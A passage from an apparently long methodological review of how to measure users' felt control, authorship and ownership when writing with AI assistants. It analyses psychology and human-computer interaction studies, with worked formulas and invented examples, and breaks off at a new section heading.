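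Users may judge their control by a different standard as they get used to help. On Wang and Pushkarna's scale, 3 meant that the system had "preserved" a person's sense of agency, but someone whose usual tool writes most of their emails may have a different idea of how much agency there was to preserve. Users may also miss gradual changes. Most of Collier's participants couldn't tell when the computer's share of the steering differed by 10 percentage points, though most could at 20 or more. Neither point shows directly that standards shift, but both make a rating from the first day hard to compare with one from a month later.

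One check is to have users rate the same invented case both times, such as a man who asks for a draft, changes two words and sends it. The correction is

adjusted change = change in own rating − change in rating of the invented case.

Suppose a user rates her own control at 5 out of 7 on both occasions, but her rating of the man's control rises from 3 to 4.5. Her adjusted change is 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, which suggests she now feels less control but rates control more generously. This assumes she judges the man's control and her own by the same standard.

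### Rewriting "I felt in control of the AI"

Both women in the invitation example could agree with this statement, because the one who asked for a refusal got one and the one who asked what to say got an answer. The statement doesn't distinguish between them because it measures control of the assistant, not control of the reply. The four items below separate the kinds of control that this statement combines.

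| Aspect | Item | She had already decided to decline | She asked "What should I say to this?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | "I decided whether to accept or decline." | Agrees | May agree less, if she noticed the draft's role |
| Steering | "I could get the assistant to write what I wanted." | Agrees | Not applicable, since she gave no directions |
| Ability to refuse | "I could easily have rejected the draft and sent something else." | Agrees | Agrees |
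| Being influenced | "The draft changed what I said in my reply." | Agrees about the lunch | Agrees, if she noticed |

Users can answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), or choose "not applicable". The evaluator should report the four answers separately, because averaging them would bring back the original problem and because a high score for influence isn't always bad. The first woman, for example, may have thought lunch was a good idea and been glad of the suggestion. Questions about who wrote the reply are a separate matter.

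### Checking that the items differ

Different wording doesn't guarantee that the items measure different things. The best test is to change the assistant in ways that should affect one answer more than the others:

| Change to the assistant | Answer that should change most |
|---|---|
| It recommends accepting or declining before the user has thought about it | Deciding goes down |
| It ignores half of the user's requests for changes | Steering goes down |
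| It sends the draft after ten seconds unless the user cancels | Ability to refuse goes down |
| It adds a suggestion the user hadn't thought of, after she has decided | Being influenced goes up |

Some overlap is likely, since an early recommendation could also raise the influence rating. But if every change shifts all four answers by similar amounts, the items probably reflect a general opinion of the assistant. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) used a similar test, comparing more and less aligned versions of an autonomous car and a travel chatbot. It also included separate scales for trust, how creepy the technology seemed, and general interest in technology. Someone testing the four control items could add a question about satisfaction. Answers to it should correlate less with the control items than two versions of the same item correlate with each other.

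Correlations between single items are harder to interpret because noise lowers them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of item 1 × reliability of item 2).

If two items each have a reliability of 0.6, they will correlate at only about 0.6 even if they measure exactly the same thing. Researchers therefore need two or three versions of each item, at least in a pilot study, to tell whether a low correlation reflects a real difference between the items or just noise.

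If ratings on an item don't change when researchers vary what it is meant to measure, the item may be badly worded. But if different drafts lead people to send different replies and their influence ratings stay low, they may also not have noticed the drafts' influence.

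## How to ask who wrote or decided something

Evaluators can often use a log to score a user's answer about who wrote a sentence as right or wrong. They can't do this with ratings of felt control, because only the user knows how much control she felt. But people usually rely on memory and inference to say who wrote something, and both can mislead them.

### How people infer that they did something

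In 1999, Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley proposed the theory of *apparent mental causation*. They argue that people infer that their thoughts cause their actions, rather than observing it. A person feels that she caused an event if she thought of it shortly beforehand (*priority*), the thought fits what happened (*consistency*), and she sees no rival cause (*exclusivity*). The inference can be wrong in either direction. Helpers in facilitated communication saw the client as a rival cause, so they didn't recognize their own part. Wegner and Wheatley wanted to show the opposite error, in which people feel they intended something that another person did.

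In the "I Spy" experiment, a student and a confederate of the experimenters rested their fingers on a board attached to a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 toys. After about 30 seconds, the student heard music, the cue to stop. The student also heard the names of objects through headphones, supposedly as a distraction. On most trials, the confederate let the student choose where to stop. On four trials, the confederate steered the cursor to a particular toy, such as a swan, and the student heard the word "swan" 30 seconds before the stop, 5 seconds before, 1 second before or 1 second after. Students rated each stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

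The 51 students gave the forced stops an average rating of 52. Ratings were higher when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after (p < 0.05). Hearing a toy named didn't seem to draw students towards it. When students chose where to stop, they stopped an average of 7.6 cm from a toy they had just heard named, compared with 7.8 cm when the word referred to something else.

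This evidence is weaker than the experiment's fame suggests. Each student was meant to make only one forced stop at each timing, and the confederate couldn't always force it. That left 27 to 40 usable ratings per timing, and only eight students had usable ratings at all four timings. Students also rated their free stops 56 on average, just four points higher than the forced ones, so either they could hardly tell the two apart or the scale hardly captured the difference.

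It is also unclear whether the students were wrong. They were moving the mouse too, and the music was their cue to stop, so they probably intended to stop. The confederate determined only where they stopped. A student who gave a high rating may have been describing a joint action, and the scale had no option for attributing the stop to her partner.

In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman removed the shared movement. Participants stood in front of a mirror with their arms at their sides under a smock. Someone hidden behind them reached forward through the sleeves and followed recorded instructions, such as to wave or make an OK sign. Participants then rated how much they had controlled the arms and willed them to move, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

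| Experiment | What participants heard | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| First (33 people) | The same instructions | 3.00 |
| | Nothing | 2.05 |
| Second (137 people) | The same instructions | 2.46 |
| | Different instructions | 1.77 |
| | Nothing | 1.74 |
| Third (123 people, two further conditions left out) | The same instructions, 3 seconds early | 2.55 |
| | The same instructions, at the same time | 2.02 |
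| | The same instructions, 3 seconds late | 1.71 |
| | Nothing | 1.82 |

As the theory predicts, instructions raised the ratings only when they matched the movements and didn't come too late. But even the highest average in the table is below the middle of the scale, so participants hardly believed they controlled the arms. In the third experiment, hearing the instructions at the same time as the hidden person raised the rating by only 0.2, which could easily be chance. The overall effect of advance knowledge was significant because Wegner and colleagues combined this condition with three others. In one of those, participants made small matching movements under the smock and gave the highest ratings of all (2.87).

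Participants might also have guessed what the experimenters wanted to hear, although nobody in the first experiment could state the hypothesis. In the second experiment, the hidden person snapped a rubber band against their own wrist before and after the arm movements. After the movements, the snap still produced a strong skin response in participants who had heard matching instructions, but not in the others. A skin response is harder to fake than a rating, but this one was practically uncorrelated with the ratings of control (r = 0.05), so it may reflect something else, such as attention or empathy.

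Later research has mostly tested the same idea in other tasks. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* lists many conceptual replications, in which people felt that they had stopped a moving square or caused other people's emotions or eye movements. In *Everyday Magical Powers*, Pronin, Wegner and colleagues found that people were more likely to believe they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if they had first been led to think ill of the victim. These studies support the theory, but they can't show that the "I Spy" result would replicate.

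*Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, points out that inference alone has difficulty explaining changes in the sense of agency that depend on errors in predicting one's own movements. In *Schizotypy and the vicarious experience of agency*, Moore, Tang and Cioffi (2020) describe a growing consensus that motor signals and situational cues both contribute, as the cue integration account holds. Inference still plays the larger role when an assistant supplies the words.

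### When a suggestion arrives mid-sentence

Suppose the woman answering the dinner invitation types "Friday is difficult because", and her text editor suggests "I have a busy week" in grey. If she was about to type those words, her thought came before the suggestion and matches it. She would be right to think the idea was hers, although the assistant produced the words.

Suppose instead that she has no wording in mind. She reads the grey words, finds them suitable and presses Tab. The phrase was in her mind just before it entered her reply, and it matches the text. She knew what was about to appear because she had read the suggestion, just as participants in the arms experiment knew what was about to happen because they had heard it through headphones. So on Wegner and Wheatley's theory, unlike the comparator model, wording she didn't expect can feel like hers because she read it first.

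Exclusivity should work against this at first, because the grey text is a visible rival cause. But once she presses Tab, the phrase looks the same as the text she typed, and she can only rely on memory to know where it came from. So the theory predicts that she will credit the assistant if asked immediately, and be more likely to credit herself if asked later.

Effort may also lead people to mistake someone else's answer for their own. In *The Eureka Error*, Preston and Wegner had pairs of people take turns solving anagrams while doing something unrelated, such as squeezing a handgrip. People claimed their partner's answers as their own more often if they had exerted themselves while working on the problem and relaxed as the solution appeared. A suggestion that appears while a writer is struggling for a word could have the same effect, since the struggle ends just as the word appears.

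An evaluator could test these predictions by having some writers note, before the suggestion appears, how they mean to finish the sentence. The note would also show whether they already had the idea, which the editor's log can't show. But making the note would strengthen their memory of the idea, so the evaluator would need a comparison group that makes no notes.

### Four questions about authorship

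"Who is the author of this reply?" could mean at least four things. The table applies each meaning to the original case, in which the assistant drafted a line proposing lunch and the woman kept it.

| Question | Possible item | Answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produced the words? | "Who wrote the sentence about lunch?" | The assistant | The log |
| Who had the idea? | "Who first thought of proposing lunch?" | The assistant, unless she already had lunch in mind | The log, and any notes she made beforehand |
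| Whose work does it feel like? | "This reply feels like my own work." | Only she can say | There is no outside check |
| Whose name should be on it? | "Who should sign this reply?" | She should, by ordinary custom | Rules and customs, where they exist |

"Who decided to propose lunch?" is another separate question. Her answer may depend on whether she thinks leaving a line in counts as deciding, so it also helps to ask whether she considered taking it out.

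Evaluators who ask about ownership should name what the person might own. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 writers who had tried co-writing systems, and distinguished ownership based on style, concepts and effort. They also cite a study by Reza and colleagues in which academic writers valued the ideas in their work, while creative writers valued the form and language. A novelist and a scientist could therefore get the same help with their wording and give different answers to "Is this text yours?" An evaluator who compares creative and academic writers should ask about wording, ideas and effort separately.

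Researchers often measure psychological ownership by asking several questions. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) asked people about stories that an AI system had generated from their prompts. They averaged the answers to four questions, which covered personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. The answers were highly consistent with each other (α = 0.94). They might be less consistent in other settings, because a manager, for example, may feel fully responsible for a letter that her assistant drafted without feeling any emotional connection to it.

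### The AI Ghostwriter Effect

People can feel that a text isn't theirs and still put their name on it. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, studied this with postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. In their first study, 30 people each produced four postcards: one they wrote themselves, one they made by editing up to 30 words of an AI draft, one they chose from three AI drafts, and one AI draft they couldn't change. All of them believed the system, GPT-3, had learned their writing style, though this was true for only half. They then uploaded each postcard to a blog-style website and typed an author's name into an empty field.

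Participants also answered "To whom should this text belong?" on a slider from −50 (me) to +50 (the AI). They placed the postcard they had written themselves much closer to "me" than any of the three kinds of AI postcard. Ratings for the AI postcards didn't differ significantly, even though people felt more control when they edited a draft than when they only chose or received one. Training the system on a person's own writing didn't significantly change the ratings either.

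People usually put AI postcards on the AI's side of the slider, but for each kind of AI postcard, only six or seven of the 30 people named the AI as an author. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI Ghostwriter Effect.

In their second study, 96 people each received two finished postcards, supposedly one by an AI system and one by a human ghostwriter called Sasha. GPT-3 had written both. This time, participants chose authors from a list that included their own name, "AI", "GPT-3", "Human" and "Sasha".

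| | AI ghostwriter | Human ghostwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Named the ghostwriter as an author | 71 of 96 (74%) | 79 of 96 (82%) |
| Did not | 25 of 96 (26%) | 17 of 96 (18%) |

Draxler and colleagues report that people named the AI significantly less often than the human, but their test statistic (χ² = 31.92) can't be right. They used McNemar's test, which compares the people who named only the human with those who named only the AI:

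χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of those two groups. The table fixes n₁ − n₂ at 79 − 71 = 8, so the numerator is 64. The groups must contain between 8 and 42 people altogether, which gives a χ² between 1.5 and 8. The result is significant only if the total is 16 or fewer, and the counts don't settle that. The safest conclusion is that somewhat more people named the human, and that this may be chance.

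The wording of the form seems to have mattered much more. When people received a postcard ready-made, 23% named the AI as its author if they had to type a name, and 74% did if they could pick one from a list. The studies also differed in other ways. For example, the second put the AI next to a human ghostwriter, which may have made people think about credit. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't compare disclosure rates for two assistants unless both groups of users filled in the same form.

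The slider may also be a poor measure of ownership, because "To whom *should* this text belong?" is a question about a right, whereas psychological ownership is a feeling. The author field has a similar problem. A name on a postcard normally shows who sent it, so someone who signs an AI-written postcard may not be claiming to have written it. In the second study, the slider and the choice of author were only weakly correlated (0.24 for the AI and 0.26 for Sasha), as one would expect if people treated them as different questions.

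### Credit for the same contribution

The second study comes close to the right design for measuring credit, because the two ghostwriters provided the same kind of text and differed mainly in what participants believed about them. Participants felt slightly more ownership of the text when they thought an AI had written it (0.21 standard deviations, p = 0.043), but their ratings of control didn't differ. Of 96 participants, 63 said it should be mandatory to mark a human ghostwriter's help, and 59 said the same for an AI.

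Their reasons help explain why credit may differ. Some worried about hurting a human writer's feelings or thought that people own what they write. Several compared the AI to a word processor, which nobody lists as an author. These reasons concern what people owe a helper, and a person can know that an AI wrote every word without owing it anything.

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by He and colleagues with a similar result. People recognised what an AI system had contributed to a shared text but consistently gave it less credit than they gave a human collaborator. How much credit they gave also depended on the type of contribution, who took the initiative and their own values.

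This makes credit ratings harder to interpret. If users say that an assistant deserves 20% of the credit for a report, they may have done most of the work themselves, or they may think that software deserves little credit whatever it does. An evaluator can estimate the second effect by showing people the same record of who contributed what and telling half of them that the helper was a person. Customs for crediting software may also change. Draxler's participants answered in 2022, before *Nature* published its policy on listing text generators as authors.

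### Testing people's memory against the log

In a *source-memory test*, people see items from an earlier session and say where each one came from. The researcher checks their answers against a record of that session. Psychologists distinguish source memory from *item memory*, which is only knowing that one has seen the item before.

*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) used such a test with 184 people. Each participant came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so they could have it for both steps, only one of them, or neither. To prevent them from ignoring the chatbot when they had it, the study only let them paste text from it and delete words.

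About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the study would test their memory. The table gives the model's estimates of how often participants were right.

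| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92% | 92% |
| With AI | Alone | 38% | 79% |
| Alone | With AI | 64% | 80% |
| With AI | With AI | 79% | 89% |

People who got an idea with the chatbot's help and then wrote the sentence themselves wrongly credited themselves with the idea 62% of the time, which made them less accurate than chance. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for these ideas and was slightly higher when they were wrong than when they were right, so it did not help identify their mistakes. At the end, people overestimated their overall accuracy by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

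Zindulka and colleagues conclude that mixed workflows are especially hard to remember. This may be partly because the test showed only the sentence. Someone who remembers writing a sentence may assume that the idea was hers too, which is right only when both came from the same source. If people had always given the same answer to both questions, the two percentages in each mixed row would add up to 100. They add up to 117 and 144, so people often told the two sources apart, but probably not always. Showing the original keywords as well would be a fairer test of memory for ideas.

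The log recorded whether the chatbot was available for a task, not where the idea came from. If a participant typed her own idea into the chatbot and pasted back a better phrased version, her answer "on my own" would count as a mistake. An evaluator should keep the full prompts and have someone check whether the idea appears there first.

Some correct answers may also come from style instead of memory. Most participants (58%) said the writing style had helped them decide. A simple check is to have strangers guess the source of the same sentences. If they get 55% right and the writers get 80%, style alone doesn't explain the writers' score.

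### Poor memory or a bias towards "mine"

A person who claims an assistant's sentence as her own may have forgotten where it came from, or she may tend to say "mine" whenever she is unsure. The number of mistakes doesn't distinguish the two, but a simple model can. Let *s* be the probability that she remembers the source of a sentence she recognises, and *g* the probability that she guesses "mine" when she doesn't. Then

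P("mine" | her sentence) = s + (1 − s)g

P("mine" | AI sentence) = (1 − s)g.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *s*, and dividing the second line by 1 − *s* gives *g*. In this invented example, three users each recognise 50 sentences of their own and 50 of the assistant's.

| User | Own sentences called "mine" | AI sentences called "mine" | Right out of 100 | Memory (*s*) | Guesses "mine" (*g*) |
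|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 20 | 60 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Beth | 45 | 20 | 75 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Carla | 42 | 32 | 60 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

For Beth, *s* is 45/50 − 20/50 = 0.5, and *g* is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Ana and Beth claim the same number of the assistant's sentences, Ana because she remembers little and Beth mostly because she says "mine" when in doubt. Ana and Carla have equally poor memories and give the same number of right answers, but only Carla is biased. A visible record of who wrote what would help all three. A reminder that the assistant wrote half of the text might alone correct much of Beth's error.

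Zindulka and colleagues fitted a fuller version of this model that also uses the unseen sentences. Anyone who claims to remember one of those can only be guessing its source, so these answers give extra information about guessing bias. They estimated that people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When people didn't remember, they guessed "on my own" 57% of the time for ideas but only 40% of the time for sentences, so they leaned towards claiming ideas as their own and attributing sentences to the AI.

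These averages don't describe every workflow. If people guess "on my own" for 57% of forgotten ideas, they should be right about at least 43% of the ideas they got with AI, even if they had forgotten all of them. But they were right about only 38% when they had written the sentence themselves, so their guesses must have depended on who wrote the sentence. An evaluator with enough data should therefore estimate bias separately for each kind of collaboration.

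The simple model also assumes that people remember the source of their own sentences and the assistant's equally well. If they remember their own better, the model will count some of that difference as a bias towards "mine". The scores are also noisy. With 50 sentences of each kind, Ana's memory score has a standard error of about 0.1, so the test is better suited to comparing groups than to judging one user.

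## What people report after writing with AI suggestions

Researchers who study co-writing usually ask people about a text within minutes of finishing it, while they still remember who wrote what. Most people say a text feels less like theirs if an AI system helped. How much less depends partly on design choices, such as how much text the system offers, who asks for it and whose style it imitates. Most of these researchers measure psychological ownership. Some also measure felt control, but few ask about decisions.

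### How much text the assistant offers

Early writing assistants mostly corrected grammar or suggested the next word. Gmail's Smart Compose later offered short phrases to save repetitive typing, and language models can supply whole sentences and paragraphs. Joshi and Vogel describe a study by Dhillon and colleagues (2024) in which writers felt less ownership with suggestions than without, and the drop was larger for paragraphs than for sentences. According to Carrera and colleagues, suggesting whole paragraphs may also improve the writing, so shortening suggestions to protect ownership may make the writing worse.

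Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, measured the drop for single sentences. They paid 176 people to write three texts of at least 200 words each:

- an email proposing a software partnership, without AI
- a proposal for a new product feature, with an "Ask AI" button
- a cover letter, with an "Ask Emma" button that called up a supposed style and tone coach

Each press of a button brought up one short sentence in grey, which the writer could accept with the Tab key or ignore. After each text, writers answered four ownership questions like Joshi and Vogel's, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 1.03 points (about 0.7 standard deviations) lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points (about 0.6 standard deviations) lower for the cover letter.

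People felt less attached to the proposal and the cover letter than to the email, but they were more satisfied with them (about 5.4 and 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8) and reported less effort. Raters judged the proposals slightly worse than the emails (by 0.28 points out of 7) and found no clear difference between the cover letters and the emails.

The AI system supplied about 30% of the words in the assisted texts, so people had good reason to feel less ownership of them, and the drop isn't necessarily a mistake or a harm. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because each kind of help came with a different kind of text. People may feel more attached to a job application than to a business email even if they write both alone. To separate the effect of the help from the effect of the text, Zhang and colleagues would have needed some people to write the proposal and the cover letter without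 AI.

### Who asks for the text and who puts it in

People often say they feel in control because they decide when the assistant helps. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants wrote a cover letter using one. They could request suggestions for the next sentence, type instructions, and edit or reject whatever came back. On 5-point scales, they reported a strong sense of control and ownership. In interviews, they said this was because they could ask when they liked and reject what they didn't like, the suggestions were short, and the assistant never pushed them to use it. A few felt they lost some control when they ran out of ideas or time and kept asking for more suggestions.

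These explanations are plausible, but Rismani and colleagues didn't vary any of the features that people praised, and nobody wrote a letter without AI. Zhang's editor had the same features and ownership still fell, so on-demand, easily rejected suggestions may reduce the loss of ownership but don't prevent it.

Rismani and colleagues varied how much people knew about the assistant. Half watched a video on how to use it, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it works. The assistant sometimes offered sentences with deliberate errors. People who had seen the longer video accepted more of these sentences relative to the length of their letters, and their letters contained more errors (d = 0.67). They didn't report less control, but the control questions may have missed a small difference because people's answers to them weren't very consistent with each other (α = 0.66).

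Joshi and Vogel cite two other studies that compared ways of writing with AI. Lehmann and colleagues found that people felt more ownership when they inserted suggestions themselves than when the system inserted them. Li and colleagues found that participants felt less ownership when the AI acted as the writer than when it acted as an editor. These participants were willing to accept lower pay in exchange for the AI's help, so some people evidently consider the help worth the loss of ownership.

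Lou and colleagues had 22 students revise other people's essays using AI feedback, given either in a chat window or as comments attached to particular passages. The chat replies averaged 302 words and the comments 29. When the task was to fix grammar and wording, students pasted an average of 199 words at a time with the chat and 35 with the comments. When they had used the comments, they agreed more strongly that they were "the main contributor" (4.0 vs. 2.3) and that they had been in control (4.1 vs. 3.5).

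The difference in control was only about a third as large as the difference in contribution. This makes sense because a student who pastes in a whole revised essay could have done something else, so she may well feel in control, but she can hardly call herself the main contributor. Using the comments also took much more effort (73 vs. 41 points on a standard workload questionnaire). The students were revising essays they hadn't written, so these ratings apply to the revision, not the whole essay.

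A control can make people feel in charge even if it does nothing. In one of Carrera's three interfaces, writers could choose a tone and style from menus and set "Creativity" and "Verbosity" with sliders. None of these settings affected the text, but five of the six people who used this interface described them as important points of control. If a new settings panel makes people feel more in control, evaluators should therefore check whether the settings change the output.

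### How much the writer puts in

In an earlier study, Joshi and Vogel required people to write prompts of 3 to 150 words, and an AI system generated short stories from them. People felt more ownership of the stories when they wrote longer prompts, though Lou and colleagues note that the benefit levelled off as the prompt approached the length of the story.

In their 2026 experiments, Joshi and Vogel made short prompts tedious to submit instead of setting a minimum length, which users of a real product would probably resent. Anyone who wrote fewer than 150 words had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The more they wrote, the less they had to hold or slide. In the second experiment, an AI system also asked questions that suggested how to expand the prompt. The table shows rounded medians, with ownership on a scale from 0 to 100.

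| | Ordinary button | Hold the button | Move the slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (29 people): words in prompt | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Experiment 1: ownership | 28 | 41 | 48 |
| Experiment 2 (30 people): words in prompt | 19 | 155 | 151 |
| Experiment 2: ownership | 40 | 59 | 49 |

Both techniques led to longer prompts and a stronger sense of ownership. But in the two tedious conditions, the AI's questions added over 100 words to the typical prompt without significantly raising ownership above its level in the first experiment. Ownership correlated more strongly with how mentally demanding people found the task (0.50 and 0.62) than with the number of words they wrote (0.28 and 0.37). Thinking about the story may therefore matter more for ownership than writing a longer prompt.

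One participant said that moving the slider created "a slightly deeper connection" because it felt like work, although it gave the participant no additional say in the plot. If this kind of work makes people feel more ownership, a designer can increase that feeling without increasing their actual agency.

The order of the conditions makes the results harder to interpret. Everyone used the ordinary button first, because Joshi and Vogel worried that people would otherwise carry over the habit of writing long prompts. But people may have become more involved in the task by their second or third story. A comparison group that used the ordinary button three times would show how much ownership rises with practice alone.

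### Whose voice the suggestions imitate

Half of Zhang's participants submitted a sample of their writing before they started. A language model summarised its style in five points, and the assistant used the summary when it suggested sentences. These people rated their ownership 0.43 points higher on average. However, that average includes the email, which everyone wrote without AI, so personalisation couldn't have helped there. The results for each text are more informative:

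| Text | Gain from personalisation | Drop from the email, without personalisation | Drop from the email, with personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, no AI | 0.10 | | |
| Proposal, "Ask AI" | 0.34 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Cover letter, "Ask Emma" | 0.86 | 1.23 | 0.47 |

The average gain for the two assisted texts was 0.60 points, but only the gain for the cover letter was statistically significant. With personalised suggestions, people's ownership of the cover letter was no longer significantly lower than of the email. Zhang and colleagues suggest that personalisation works best in combination with a coach like Emma. It could just as well work best for cover letters, where people want to sound like themselves. The experiment can't separate these explanations because Emma helped only with cover letters.

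People who received personalised suggestions also used more of them. The AI's share of the text was 5 percentage points higher across all three texts, or about 7 points higher in the two assisted texts if the emails contained no AI text. These people therefore felt more ownership even though they had written slightly less of the text themselves. This doesn't prove that they had less actual agency, because a suggested sentence in a writer's own style may be close to what she would have written anyway.

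It is also possible that the personalised group felt more ownership mainly because they expected the suggestions to sound like them, since only they had handed over a writing sample. That would fit the postcard study behind the AI Ghostwriter Effect, where everyone expected personalised text and real personalisation made no significant difference. Researchers could test this by collecting writing samples from everyone but using them to personalise suggestions for only half the participants. Style may also matter for reasons other than resemblance. Carrera and colleagues cite a study by Kadoma and colleagues in which writers' sense of ownership depended on whether the suggestions sounded hesitant or assertive.

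### Answering questions instead of writing

In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, people felt less agency and control when the assistant asked them questions about an email and drafted a reply from their answers than when they prompted it or wrote the reply themselves. One question, for example, was whether they would take on a role at work. Replying by answering questions was faster and less tiring than the other two methods. The controlled experiment had only 12 participants, all Japanese, who replied to six emails with each method.

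The drop looks dramatic because participants agreed so closely on the ranking. The statistic for this agreement, Kendall's W, is

W = χ² / (n(k − 1)),

where χ² is the result of a Friedman test, n the number of people and k the number of conditions. For agency, this gives 22.8 / (12 × 2) = 0.95. The same formula gives only 0.17 and 0.24 for ownership in Joshi and Vogel's two experiments. But W doesn't measure how far the ratings fell. If all 12 people had given 7 points to writing alone, 6 to prompting and 5 to answering questions, W would be 1. The experiment shows that nearly everyone felt less agency when answering questions, but W can't show whether they felt a little less or a lot less.

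The wording of the agency question matters even more. People were asked whether they felt that they had written the replies. Someone who has mostly ticked boxes can truthfully disagree without having lost control over what the reply says. Ticking boxes may even have made people's decisions more explicit. If the woman with the dinner invitation had to tick "accept" or "decline", she would have to decide before she saw a draft. An item such as "I decided whether to accept or decline" might have favoured the question-based approach.

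The laboratory emails also left people little to decide for themselves, because they had originally been sent to volunteers and the researchers supplied details such as the recipient's schedule. In a second study, people used the system for five days to answer their own emails. The researchers analysed the experiences of eight people, three of whom reported less agency and control. One said he had gone from author to editor, and another compared the process to an assembly line. The other five noticed no change, and explained that the emails concerned their own affairs, that they had checked the drafts carefully, or that they had replaced words they wouldn't normally use.

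People may therefore lose less agency when the decisions are really theirs. This conclusion is tentative because the field study used interviews instead of ratings and had no comparison condition. Participants also avoided using the system for emails they considered private. One of the three who felt less agency said that when her professor later asked about something from their emails, she sometimes couldn't remember it.

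### Disowning what one approved, owning what one couldn't do

In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe two recent tasks they had done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that didn't. Only 42% said they could "definitely" have done the first task without AI, compared with 63% for the second. These results suggest that ownership doesn't depend only on how much work people did, since they would then feel the least ownership of things they couldn't have made by themselves.

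People disowned work that they had only approved. One wrote, "I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." By contrast, two respondents felt strongly that what they had made with AI was theirs. They had long wanted to produce children's books or graphic novels but couldn't illustrate them, and with AI they got the pictures they had imagined.

These reports make sense if people feel that work belongs to whoever decides what it should be. An author who can't draw may still know exactly what a picture should show, and can reject every version that gets it wrong. Someone who approves a routine email could easily have written it, but has let the assistant decide what to say. *PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from interviews with 15 people who replied to posts from online mental health communities. An assistant either drafted their replies or revised what they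 had written. Participants' sense of ownership depended partly on how much text the AI supplied, but also on whether the message was their own and whether they kept the final say over how to express it.

However, Rismani's participants, like Carrera's, meant different things by ownership. The author with the AI-generated pictures owns them if ownership comes from having the ideas, but not if it comes from doing the drawing.

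Jon Pierce and colleagues developed a theory for workplaces that helps connect these findings. They proposed that people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, knowing it intimately, and investing themselves in it. Approving a draft after a quick look involves little of any of these. Directing an illustration involves much control and investment, while moving Joshi and Vogel's slider involves some investment but no control. Lack of knowledge would explain why one of Wei's respondents, who didn't understand a codebase, disowned it and didn't feel responsible for it.

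The theory might also explain why bad suggestions can increase ownership. Some of Wei's respondents said a failed draft had helped them work out what they wanted. Rejecting it took effort and control that a good first draft might not have required.

The survey is more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them. Only 52 people completed it. Most were recruited through the researchers' own networks, and many were heavy users of AI. Respondents also chose which tasks to describe, and many probably picked a project they cared about as the task they owned and a chore as the other. The 42% and 63% may therefore mean that people delegate chores they could do themselves. They don't show that being unable to do something increases ownership of the result.

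### When ownership stands in for agency

Zhang and colleagues discuss agency at length but measured only ownership, so their results don't show whether people felt less in control of the proposal and the cover letter. Felt control and ownership can differ, as in the postcard study, where editing a draft raised felt control without significantly raising ownership.

The names researchers give their measures can also be misleading, so it helps to compare the questions themselves. The last row of the table comes from *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of people preparing for a negotiation with AI.

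| Source | Name of the measure | What people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Psychological ownership | Ownership, responsibility, personal and emotional connection |
| *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* | Sense of agency | Whether they were the ones who wrote the reply |
| Lou and colleagues | Sense of control | Whether they felt in control of the revision |
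| *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* | Decision agency | Whether they controlled the process, could choose which suggestions to use, and felt constrained by the system |

The negotiation study is a good model because it also measured ownership, with three separate questions. This lets researchers see when a design change raises ownership without changing decision agency. With a single scale for both, an improvement in style could look like an increase in control.

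The best-supported finding is that people feel less ownership when an AI system supplies sentences or longer passages. Studies have found this with emails, proposals, postcards and other texts, usually by comparing the same people writing with and without AI. There is also reasonable evidence that people feel more ownership when they put more thought or work into the result, since Lou's comments and both of Joshi and Vogel's techniques raised effort and ownership together. The evidence about felt control is much thinner, consisting mainly of a modest difference among 22 students and a consistent ranking by 12 people answering emails.

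### Paid strangers and first impressions

Most participants in these experiments wrote about invented situations and had no reason to send the result to anyone, so they may have cared less about saying what they meant than people who write for themselves. Pay can also affect how participants use an assistant. Zhang's participants earned $8 plus up to $10 if their texts scored well, and they knew that advanced vocabulary would count in their favour. This gave them a reason to accept polished sentences they might have rejected in a real application.

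We know even less about what happens when people use an assistant for months. The email field study followed only eight users for five days, so it can't show whether the early loss of agency fades. People may feel more ownership as they learn to steer an assistant, or they may adjust their idea of what counts as writing something. They may also stop checking what the assistant writes. One participant, who had found the system helpful and wanted to keep using it, expected that she might eventually send its drafts without reading them.

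## How to check felt agency against the assistant's actual influence

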